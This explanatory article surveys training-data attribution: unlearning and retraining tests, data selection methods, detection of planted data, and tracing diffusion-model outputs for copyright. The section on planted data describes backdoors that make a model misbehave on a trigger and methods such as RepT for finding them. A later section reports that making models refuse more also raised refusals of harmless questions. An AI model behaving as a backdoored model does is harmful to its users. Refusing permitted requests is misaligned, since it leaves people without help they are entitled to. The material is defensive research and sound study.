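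Customer support was the highest-scoring format for SocialIQA. Literature and social life had positive scores for SocialIQA but negative scores for the other three tests, for which technical documentation and academic writing had strong positive scores. The contrast between social and scientific topics was sharper for the two reasoning tests than for the two knowledge tests.

The type with the highest score for SocialIQA was literature in the customer-support format. It consists largely of short questions and answers for book clubs and makes up only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion classified documents. Because Matlin and colleagues sampled small and large types equally, a type's score measures the average influence of its documents, not the type's total contribution to training.

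This type also strongly affects the comparison between tests. Its score is 16 standard deviations above the average and accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Without it, the correlations rise to between 0.35 and 0.37, so SocialIQA still stands out, but less sharply.

It is also unclear whether the profile describes social reasoning in general or just SocialIQA. Industrial and health documentation ranked highest for NegotiationToM, a test about what negotiators want and believe. The book-club material was not among the top 20 types for ToMBench, another test of reasoning about people's minds.

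### Making a model forget

Matlin and colleagues then tested the scores by unlearning, which means fine-tuning a finished model to become worse at predicting chosen documents. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an online companion to the study, describes the comparison. For each of the 24 topics, one version of the model unlearned the 200 documents with the most influence on a test, and another unlearned 1,000 random documents on the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents, as Matlin and colleagues report on their project page:

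| Test | Ability | Extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA was clear, even though the random set was five times as large. On the other benchmarks it was weak, absent or reversed. A gradient method should pass this check easily. TrackStar picks documents whose gradients align with the benchmark's, so making the model worse at those documents should also make it worse at the benchmark. The failure on ARC-Challenge is therefore more surprising than the success on SocialIQA.

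The comparison was also between documents on the same topic, so it supports the choice of documents within literature, for example, but doesn't show that literature matters more than software for social reasoning. And unlearning a document is not the same as never having trained on it.

Matlin and colleagues repeated the work on two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, each with its own training data. Unlearning again had a selective effect, but the pattern of influential text types differed. The link between social reasoning and particular kinds of text may therefore depend on the training data.

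### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Retraining is a stronger check than unlearning, and it is practical for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai and colleagues) used retraining to study how models learn a grammatical pattern from sentences that don't contain it. Many of the sentences Sindlinger and colleagues found were of this kind.

Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested 15 patterns with pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". For each pattern and model, they then followed four steps:

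1. Score every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for the correct sentences.
2. Use hand-written rules to exclude sentences that contain the pattern.
3. Remove the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remain, about 2.5% of the training data.
4. Retrain with the same starting parameters and data order, and test the new model on different sentence pairs.

For comparison, they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. They retrained 270 models in total, including those for this and other comparisons. Removing the influential sentences did more damage for every pattern in all five models, with an extra loss of 3 to 44 percentage points (median about 12).

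Shared vocabulary does not explain the effect, because removing sentences chosen by BM25, which ranks text by word overlap, did less damage. The influential sentences also helped mainly with specific patterns rather than with grammar in general. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

For the five patterns that were common enough, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern, which again had a smaller effect than removing the indirect examples. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence, because they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence, and they left many direct examples in the data.

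The retraining shows that the selected sentences matter as a group. To find out why, Dai and colleagues analyzed the sentences' structure. One influential sentence for the pattern in "this sketch" was "It is not positioned to compete with those products", which has a similar link between "those" and a plural noun. The rules didn't count it as direct evidence because "products" wasn't on the list of test words. In the 11 patterns where they could make the comparison, influential sentences met the rules' structural conditions more often than random sentences did, typically by a factor of 4.7.

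As this example shows, "indirect" can mean the same grammar with different words. The rules may also have missed some direct examples, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

The influential sentences for related patterns overlapped by 11.7% on average, compared with 5.8% for unrelated patterns. Retraining without the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on related patterns by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 points on unrelated ones, which supports the attribution scores in this case.

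The largest losses were generally on patterns that the original models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For these patterns, removing sentences may have changed the models' preferences for particular test phrasings rather than their knowledge of grammar. The influential sentences may also differ for larger models, since Grosse and colleagues found that influence depends less on shared words as models grow.

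## Can attribution tell which training data to keep or remove?

Choosing training data requires less accurate attribution scores than explaining a single answer does, because errors in individual scores can cancel out over thousands of examples. Researchers can also test the choice directly by checking whether the chosen data produces a better model than the same amount of data picked at random.

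### Selecting fine-tuning data with LESS

LESS selects examples that should improve a model at a particular task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, started with about 270,000 instructions with answers, plus a handful of examples of the task they wanted to improve. The method has five steps:

1. **Warm up.** Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each.
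2. **Compute each candidate's update.** At every checkpoint, calculate the step that the Adam optimizer would take on the candidate. Compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. **Compute the target gradients.** Average the gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as each language in a multilingual test.
4. **Compare them.** Score each candidate by its similarity to the target gradients.
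5. **Train.** Fine-tune the model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

If $\Gamma_c(z)$ is the Adam update for candidate $z$ at checkpoint $c$, $g_{c,j}$ is the target gradient for subtask $j$, and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate, the score is

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_c \eta_c \cos\left(g_{c,j},\, \Gamma_c(z)\right)$$

This method is close to TracIn, but it uses Adam's updates instead of plain gradients. It also uses cosine similarity instead of the inner product, because the inner product would favor short answers.

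The method uses gradients to choose training data, but those gradients depend on what the model has already trained on. The warm-up addresses this circularity. When the gradients came from the original Llama 2 model, with no warm-up, the method barely beat random data, with an average score of 46.2 on three tests compared with 46.0. The full method scored 49.3.

Across three models and three tests, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. In five of the nine cases, it also beat training on all the data. Some of the examples it selected suggest that it relies on more than surface features. For a Bengali question about a passage, text search returned Bengali text from an unrelated task, while LESS returned an English question about a passage.

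Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on one A100 processor, though they can be reused for other target tasks. Data selected with the 7-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 13-billion-parameter model and for a model from another family. Like other methods that add up individual scores, LESS does nothing to avoid choosing two copies of the same example.

### Selecting pretraining data with DsDm

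Developers often filter pretraining text by how closely it resembles sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia and books. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) found that two such filters did no better than random selection. It proposed selecting data by its predicted effect on the model instead.

DsDm fits a linear datamodel to the loss on each target example, using TRAK to avoid thousands of training runs. It averages the datamodels' weights over the target examples and keeps the passages that lower the predicted loss most. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to 217 million passages of web text, using 125-million-parameter models as proxies for larger ones. The target examples came from three tests, one each for reading, general knowledge and predicting a passage's last word.

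On 15 other benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text matched a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute. The gains were largest on reading comprehension and world knowledge, which resemble the targets. Much of the selected text looked poor to a human reader. One passage that DsDm selected for reading comprehension was a leather sofa advertisement that contained a question.

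The twofold saving in compute covers training but not data selection. To select data, DsDm computes a gradient for every passage with each of four small models. This takes about three times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model once, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Selection therefore saves compute only if developers reuse the scores or train a much larger model.

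### Improving the dataset step by step

LESS and DsDm score the candidates once, but metagradients can be used to improve a dataset repeatedly, much as ordinary training improves parameters. In later work on metagradient descent, Engstrom and colleagues start with a random selection and record how many copies of each example it contains. They train a model, then use REPLAY to find whether slightly more of each example would raise or lower the loss on the target data. For a random share of the examples, they add a copy of those that would lower the loss and remove a copy of those that would raise it, then train again.

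They tested this on the small version of DataComp, a competition to select images and captions for a fixed training program. Their lead over the previous best method was about as large as that method's lead over random data. They also compared it with LESS on instruction data for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Training data | Reasoning test (BBH) | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
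| LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains are modest given that the method retrains the model and differentiates through the training run at every step. It also showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples.

Attribution may be more valuable when collecting an example takes much more work than scoring it. Robots that learn by imitation, for instance, need people to steer them through each demonstration. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to decide which demonstrations to collect next. A model that handles both images and text proposes tasks, such as putting a cup in a sink in a mock kitchen. People record a few demonstrations of each task, and MAGIC estimates how much each demonstration lowers the robot's error on a small set of examples from the place where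 the robot will work. People then record the next batch for the task with the highest average score. GUILD also periodically proposes new tasks that resemble the successful ones.

In tests with a real robot, GUILD improved average performance by about 25% over collecting data equally from all the proposed tasks. It also did better on average than two experts with four to five years of experience, and in simulation it beat the average of eight roboticists. The evidence from the real robot is limited because there were only four target tasks and 20 trials of each trained robot. At a true success rate of 50%, chance would typically shift a result from 20 trials by 11 percentage points.

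### Is selection worth the compute?

If scoring takes a lot of compute, a model trained on the selected data should be compared with a model trained for longer using the same total compute. Yin and Rush (2024) made this comparison in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, training over 600 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found that gradient-based selection was almost never the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

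Selecting training data with gradients can take more compute than it saves. If running a model on an example takes one unit of compute, computing the gradient brings the total to about three, the same as a training step. Scoring 100,000 examples therefore takes 300,000 units, and training once on the best 5% takes another 15,000. Training once on all 100,000 would take only 300,000. If the scoring model is a tenth of the size, scoring and training together take 45,000 units. Yin and Rush estimate that gradient-based selection is worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times as large as the scoring model. It can also be worthwhile when the same gradients can be used for many tasks.

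Cheaper methods have also caught up in accuracy. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. These are the average scores:

| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
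| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Similarity of text embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| Similarity of internal representations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ compares averages of the model's last hidden layer, so it needs no gradients. Choosing the examples with the highest loss was much worse than choosing at random, perhaps because many of them are noise. When Ivison and colleagues selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more, RDS+ beat random selection by about two points, even after counting its compute.

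In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied the information each method uses separately from its rule for picking examples. They sorted candidates into ten groups by similarity to the target examples and trained a model on 500 examples from each. Closer groups consistently gave a lower loss on the target examples only when similarity was measured with gradients. But a lower loss didn't always mean more correct answers. Among the closest groups, text embeddings gave better test results than gradients on four of five tasks, despite a higher loss. Random subsets often matched the selection methods as the number of examples selected grew, and the best method changed when the candidates came from a different pool.

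One way to save compute is to use only the gradient of the output layer, which requires no backward pass through the network. If $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for the next token, $e_t$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the last hidden state, this gradient is

$$\sum_t (p_t - e_t)\,h_t^\top$$

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, replaced the full gradient in LESS with this one and needed about a tenth of the compute for scoring. Full gradients had taken between 97% and 99.7% of the compute that LESS used for scoring and fine-tuning together. Across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, the results differed in either direction by an average of 1.3 points from those of LESS and only 2.6 points from those of random selection, so the choice of method made little difference.

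Scoring can also happen during training, which computes gradients anyway. Liu and colleagues' *dattri-LLM* library can compare each example in a batch with a target gradient and leave out those with low scores before updating the model. Scoring this way adds almost no computation, but the rejected examples still have to be processed.

### Mislabeled or just unusual?

Self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, can flag suspicious examples without a target task. For a least-squares fit, the influence formula reduces to

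$$\text{self-influence} = (\text{residual})^2 \times \text{leverage}$$

The residual is the gap between the example's label and the model's prediction. A wrong label tends to make it large. Leverage is high for examples unlike the rest, because few similar examples constrain the model's predictions near them.

The formula shows why self-influence can catch errors that the loss misses. Suppose an unusual data point has a leverage of 0.9 and a residual of 0.5, while a typical one has a leverage of 0.002 and a residual of 1. The typical point has four times the loss, but the unusual point has a self-influence of 0.225, over 100 times higher. The unusual point's residual is small because the point has pulled the fit toward itself. A model fitted without that point would miss it by $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$.

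A neural network can memorize a wrong label, which lowers the loss on that example. In Koh and Liang's spam test, self-influence found wrong labels faster than the loss did. That advantage should be smaller if one records the loss early in training, before the network has memorized the errors. Early loss takes much less compute than self-influence and is a sensible baseline for any new method.

An example can have high self-influence because its label is wrong or because it is correct but rare. The records of a patient with a mistyped diagnosis and a patient with an unusual disease may have the same residual and leverage. Deleting every high-scoring record would remove both, and the model would then do worse on other patients with the disease. Feldman and Zhang saw a similar loss of accuracy when they removed the most memorized ImageNet images. Using self-influence to choose which labels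 a person should check is therefore safer than using it to delete examples.

Another option is to measure each example's influence on a small set of trusted examples. A wrong label usually makes the model worse on the trusted set, while a rare example should help if the set includes something similar. DsDm applies a version of this to pretraining text. Many of the passages it ranked lowest for a reading test looked relevant because they contained questions and answers, but training on them gave a worse model than training on random text.

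Zhang and colleagues tested data selection in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices problems and receives rewards for good answers. They introduced known errors by replacing the rewards for half the problems with coin flips, then selected problems whose gradients matched those of a target set. Of the problems chosen with full gradients, 27.3% had random rewards, compared with 29.7% for output-layer gradients and about 50% expected from random selection. A popular rule of thumb, choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, favored the problems with random rewards, because a coin flip makes any problem look half solved.

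### Finding planted data

People sometimes tamper with training data. They might plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing may never reveal it.

Self-influence may miss planted examples if the model learns them easily, because their losses and gradients become small. In 2022, Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd proposed renormalized influence, which removes the effect of gradient length, as cosine similarity does. A planted example with a small gradient can then rank above an unrelated one with a large gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd also used these scores to find the outputs an attacker targeted, since a small group of training examples tends to influence those outputs unusually strongly.

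No method can find every backdoor from the data alone. Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that, without further assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If every training photograph with a red collar is labeled "dog", an attacker may have arranged this, or dogs may wear red collars more often than cats do. The dataset could be identical in both cases, so detection requires an assumption about what attacks look like. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and use datamodels to search for it. That assumption would fail for a weak backdoor, and it could lead a defender to discard a strong natural feature.

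Finding the data to remove is easier once someone has seen the bad behavior. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method that describes each example by two vectors taken from one layer of the model. The first is the internal representation at the end of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first word of the answer, which indicates how the model would have to change to begin that answer. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the bad output.

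Li and colleagues mixed a small number of harmful or backdoored examples into ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned three models. The table gives the average share of planted examples among each method's top 250 results for two of them:

| Method | Harmful, Llama 2 | Harmful, Llama 3 | Backdoor, Llama 2 | Backdoor, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| LESS | 24.0% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
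| LoGra | 11.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Influence functions | 10.0% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The planted examples, as a group, caused the behavior, since models fine-tuned without them never responded to the backdoor, while models fine-tuned with them did so over 99% of the time. But the test suits RepT well, because the planted examples resemble one another and the query, and differ from everything else. If a bad behavior came from many dissimilar examples, or from ones that look harmless, similarity would be less reliable for finding them. RepT also needs a bad output to trace, so it doesn't help with a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

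### Rewriting instead of removing

Finding influential examples doesn't settle what to do with them. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues on unanswerable questions, rewriting answers as refusals worked better than deleting examples or doubling their weight. They rewrote 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, about 1,600 examples, from one end of the influence ranking or the other. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined:

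| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to encourage declining, rewritten | Examples predicted to discourage it, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Deleting an example can have little effect if the remaining data teaches much the same thing. Rewriting it gives the model something new to learn at a point where the model is sensitive. Many of the selected examples involved questions with no good answer, and some of the original responses had answered them anyway. Luo and colleagues also tried rewriting the examples that the model represented as most unanswerable. This had less effect, probably because many of those responses were already refusals. Examples from both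 ends of the influence ranking were useful, so the scores mainly helped identify which examples mattered, whatever their sign.

Rewriting also made the models more likely to decline questions they should have answered. For the larger OLMo model, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%. The problem was worse when Luo and colleagues used the same method to make that model refuse dangerous requests. The model refused more harmful requests on several benchmarks, but it did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 after they rewrote the examples predicted to encourage refusal, compared with 0.50 after they rewrote random examples.

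## Can generated images be traced to their sources, and can creators be paid on that basis?

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a training image, and the model tries to predict that noise. The loss is its average squared error:

$$L(x,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\right]$$

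Here $x_t$ is the image $x$ with the noise $\epsilon$ added, $t$ is the noise level, typically from 1 to 1,000, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise. The model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt.

Attribution methods need a number to represent the generated image, and it isn't obvious which one to use. Researchers usually use the model's loss on the finished image. The probability that the model would generate the image is a more natural choice, but *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is hard to calculate for diffusion models. Measuring the loss on the whole image may also be the wrong approach, because some training images may explain the background and others the object in front of it. Methods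 therefore differ in whether they try to explain the whole image, one step of its generation or one concept in it.

### One denoising step at a time

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) applies TRAK, the gradient method that reduces a network to a simpler model, to individual denoising steps. Other researchers call this method Journey-TRAK. At each step, it estimates which training images make the model more likely to produce the kinds of image still possible at that point.

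Georgiev and colleagues took an image of a horse that a model had generated, restarted the process from partly denoised versions of it, and used a classifier to measure how often the result was a horse. The steps count down from 1,000, and the share of horses rose sharply between steps 650 and 500. Horses began to appear among the most helpful training images at about the same point. Later, they also appeared among the most harmful ones, probably because the result was by then bound to be a horse and those training images affected only details such as its color.

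For 50 generated images, Georgiev and colleagues removed up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring training images, retrained the model, and used the new model only for steps 400 to 300. This changed the possible results more than removing the training images that looked most similar to the generated ones. They could also find training images relevant to a particular object by measuring only the patch of the picture that contained it.

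### A wrong loss that works better

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, discovered by accident that TRAK predicts retraining better with the wrong loss. Their version, D-TRAK, replaces $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$ with $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, as if the correct prediction were always zero. These are the linear datamodeling scores (LDS) for generated images, using gradients at 100 noise levels:

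| Training images | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Paintings, two styles | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Paintings, five styles | 0.20 | 0.24 |

D-TRAK with 10 noise levels beat TRAK with 100. D-TRAK also did better in a test where Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the model and generated the picture again from the same starting noise.

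The gradients of the two losses suggest a possible reason. For the correct loss, the gradient is $2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^\top \nabla\epsilon_\theta$, and for D-TRAK it is $2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top \nabla\epsilon_\theta$. Suppose the true noise in a pixel is 1, and the model predicts 0.98 once and 1.02 another time. The correct loss multiplies $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$ by −0.04 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so a small change in the prediction reverses the sign. D-TRAK multiplies it by 1.96 and 2.04. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their loss keeps more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the model's predictions depend on its parameters. When they mixed the noise and the prediction in different proportions, the mixture that corresponds to the correct loss did worst. But they have no theory that explains the result, so nobody can predict when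 D-TRAK would fail.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues did better by adapting a theoretically sounder method to diffusion models. They used EK-FAC, the structured approximation of the Hessian that Grosse and colleagues had applied to language models. Their approximation treats only the model's noise prediction as linear in the parameters, whereas the one behind TRAK makes a stronger assumption about the loss as a whole. EK-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK in every test, and a higher LDS than D-TRAK when EK-FAC used the training loss as its measured output. It was also less sensitive to the amount of damping, which is usually tuned by retraining many models.

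Some puzzles remained. Gradients from a higher noise level often predicted changes in the loss at a low noise level better than gradients from the low level itself. The method also predicted far too often that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated picture, when removal nearly always raised it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find important training images but are not yet accurate enough for copyright disputes.

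### Which images taught the model a character?

The owner of a cartoon character wants to know where the model learned the character, not where it learned to imitate pencil drawings. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing the model's predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference indicates what "Pikachu" adds, and the method then searches for training images that would shift the model's predictions in that direction.

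To test Concept-TRAK, Park and colleagues trained a model on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then asked for red triangles. The top ten training images from D-TRAK and from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), both methods for whole images, all contained triangles but nothing red. Concept-TRAK's top results were 80% triangles when the target was the shape and 90% red when it was the color.

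The comparison is uneven, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because the other methods give the user no way to specify a concept. It also checks only whether the top images contain the concept. An image search could pass this test without finding any images that affected the model.

### Unlearning the generated image

One could measure a training image's influence by making the model forget it and seeing whether the generated picture suffers, but this would take a separate run for every training image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, reverse the roles. They make the model forget the generated picture, then look for training images that it now handles worse:

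1. Take one or more steps that raise the loss on the generated picture $q$. Each changes the parameters by $\frac{\alpha}{n}F^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size, $n$ is the number of training images and $F$ approximates the curvature of the training loss.
2. Calculate how much the loss on each training image has risen.

The matrix $F$ limits movement in directions that would damage the model's other abilities. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the method did no better than choosing images at random. After one small step, the loss on training image $z$ rises by about $\frac{\alpha}{n}\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1}\nabla L(q)$. This is the influence formula with $F$ in place of the Hessian, so the method's advantage must come from measuring the actual change in loss instead of estimating it linearly.

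They tested it on a model that had learned from 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the photographs that each method ranked highest and retrained from scratch. They then measured the loss on the picture and, after generating it again from the same noise and prompt, how far its pixels had changed:

| Method | Rise in loss (thousandths), 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Pixel change (hundredths), 500 removed | Pixel change, 4,000 removed |
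|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Image similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Removing random photographs raised the loss by 3.5, because no retrained model fits the picture as well as the model that generated it, so only an increase above 3.5 counts. By that measure, unlearning and D-TRAK were about equally good, though removing the photographs D-TRAK selected changed the pixels more. Plain image similarity beat TRAK when 4,000 photographs were removed. Unlearning still has to run the model several times on every training image for each query, which would be slow for a collection of billions.

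*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for text. The researchers train one copy of the model to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then rank training passages by how much the two copies' losses differ. On a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one further training step on the top ten passages changed the text's probability by an average of 78%, compared with 57% for passages chosen by BM25, a text-search formula, and 9% for passages chosen either by TrackStar or at random.

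Both the ranking and this test ignore the direction of the change, so a high score doesn't show whether a passage made the text more or less likely. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model without the passages each method selected. Removing the passages their own method selected raised the loss most, but they tried this on only four generated texts.

### When no single image makes a difference

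All these methods depend on generated images being traceable to particular training images. Dai and Gifford tested whether they are in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), by removing images from trained models exactly, without retraining.

They built what they call a diffusion ensemble, a set of separate diffusion models each trained on a different part of the data. The program averages the models' predictions at every denoising step. To omit an image, it switches off every model trained on that image.

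Switching off every model trained on an image removes that image's influence, but it must leave at least one model trained on each other image. To ensure this, Dai and Gifford give each image its own code of 0s and 1s, with the same number of 1s in every code. A 1 in third place means that the third model trains on the image. With four models and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes. Omitting image 1100 switches off the first and second models, but the third was still trained on image 1010. With 20 models, there would be enough codes for 184,756 images.

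For each generated picture, the researchers produced every alternative that the ensemble would have generated from the same starting noise with one unit of training data missing. The picture's counterfactual radius is the distance between the original and the most different alternative. A small radius means removing any one unit would change the picture little.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, faces and paintings. A unit was one image in 16 ensembles, all the photographs of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. For all three kinds of unit, the average radius fell as the number of training images grew. It followed an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in images divided it by about the same factor. The law explained 85% of the variation when they compared pixels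 and 59% when they compared the images' content.

Several checks support the result:

- **Ordinary retraining.** They trained 1,282 standard models on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, one for each possible omission and one for each full set. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
- **A fixed share of the data.** In a large collection, one image is a smaller part of the whole. When they always omitted 1/96 of the data, the radius still fell.
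- **Prompts and training time.** The radius also fell in ensembles that followed text prompts, and when every image appeared equally often in training.

A continuous radius is almost never exactly zero, so they also trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were only black or white. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, no omission changed any pixel.

They then measured how often visual similarity gives the wrong answer. Suppose the training image closest to a generated picture is a certain landscape. If the ensemble draws a picture without that landscape's data, and the landscape is still the closest match, it can't have been the cause. The false attribution rate is

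$$\text{FAR} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is how often the match survives the omission of the matched unit and $p_2$ is how often it survives the omission of a random other one. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the rate is 0.75. In two series of 62 ensembles, it rose almost steadily with the amount of training data. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, one picture most resembled an 18th-century view by Thomas Jones, yet it stayed largely the same when Dai and Gifford omitted all of Jones's work.

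### No single cause is not no contribution

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's large image generators. This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, because commercial models may learn from a billion images, thousands of times as many as their largest ensemble did, and they tested attribution to artists with only two ensembles. Still, the trend makes it likely that a typical picture from a commercial model has no single source, although Dai and Gifford note that commercial models produce near-copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million.

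The ensemble architecture could bias the results in either direction. Switching off a model also discards what it learned from other images, which exaggerates the effect of omitting an image. But averaging many models may make the ensemble less dependent on any one image than an ordinary generator is. The retraining check confirms the trend only for small sets of digits.

The larger limit is that Dai and Gifford omitted one unit at a time, and a group of similar images can matter even if no single one does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, with enough training data, even removing a random half barely changed the probability of a generated image, presumably because the model learned the same things from the other half. But Wang and colleagues could noticeably alter a picture by removing fewer than 0.5% of the photographs, because they chose the ones most relevant to it. Dai and Gifford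 accept that attribution to groups remains possible. They suspect that redundancy in the data causes the effect. If so, removing duplicates might make single sources easier to identify.

### What the finding means in court

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Computational Copyright* that a US infringement claim usually has to establish access and similarity. For AI, they interpret access as whether a particular training example influenced the output. Courts have mostly had to rely on similarity because nobody could check for that influence. Dai and Gifford suggest that a developer could now deny access by showing that no single training example caused the output.

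That defense shows that the output didn't depend on one copy of a work, but it doesn't show that the developer never copied the work. In his column on the study, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) gives the example of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Without the original, a model might still reproduce the painting from parodies and glimpses of it in other pictures. Dai told Yavuz it was ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

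James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if attribution worked, courts could use it to determine whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. He expects it to fail for the models that matter, so courts will need other evidence. It is an open question whether the same is true of language models.

Several lawsuits could test these arguments. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) mentions the suit by Disney, NBCUniversal and DreamWorks against the image generator Midjourney, and Deng and colleagues list music companies' suits against the song generators Suno and Udio. But some disputes don't depend on outputs. Authors' claims that Anthropic had used pirated books for training led to a \$1.5 billion settlement, and tracing the model's answers would not have changed how the company got the books.

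### Dividing revenue by contribution

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying copyright owners for each generated work by Shapley value, an owner's average added value over all orders in which the data could be assembled. The value of a set of owners $S$ is how much more likely their data makes the work $x$:

$$v(S) = \log\frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}$$

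Here $p_S$ is the probability under a model trained on those owners' data and $p_\emptyset$ is the probability under one trained only on public-domain data. Each owner's share is their Shapley value divided by the total, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose Ana's drawings alone make a picture 8 times as likely, Ben's alone make it twice as likely, and together they make it 32 times as likely. In powers of two, the values are 3, 1 and 5. Ana's drawings add 3 if they are added first and 4 if they are added second, an average of 3.5. Ben's average 1.5. If the developer splits a dollar between them in proportion to these averages, Ana gets 70 cents and Ben gets 30.

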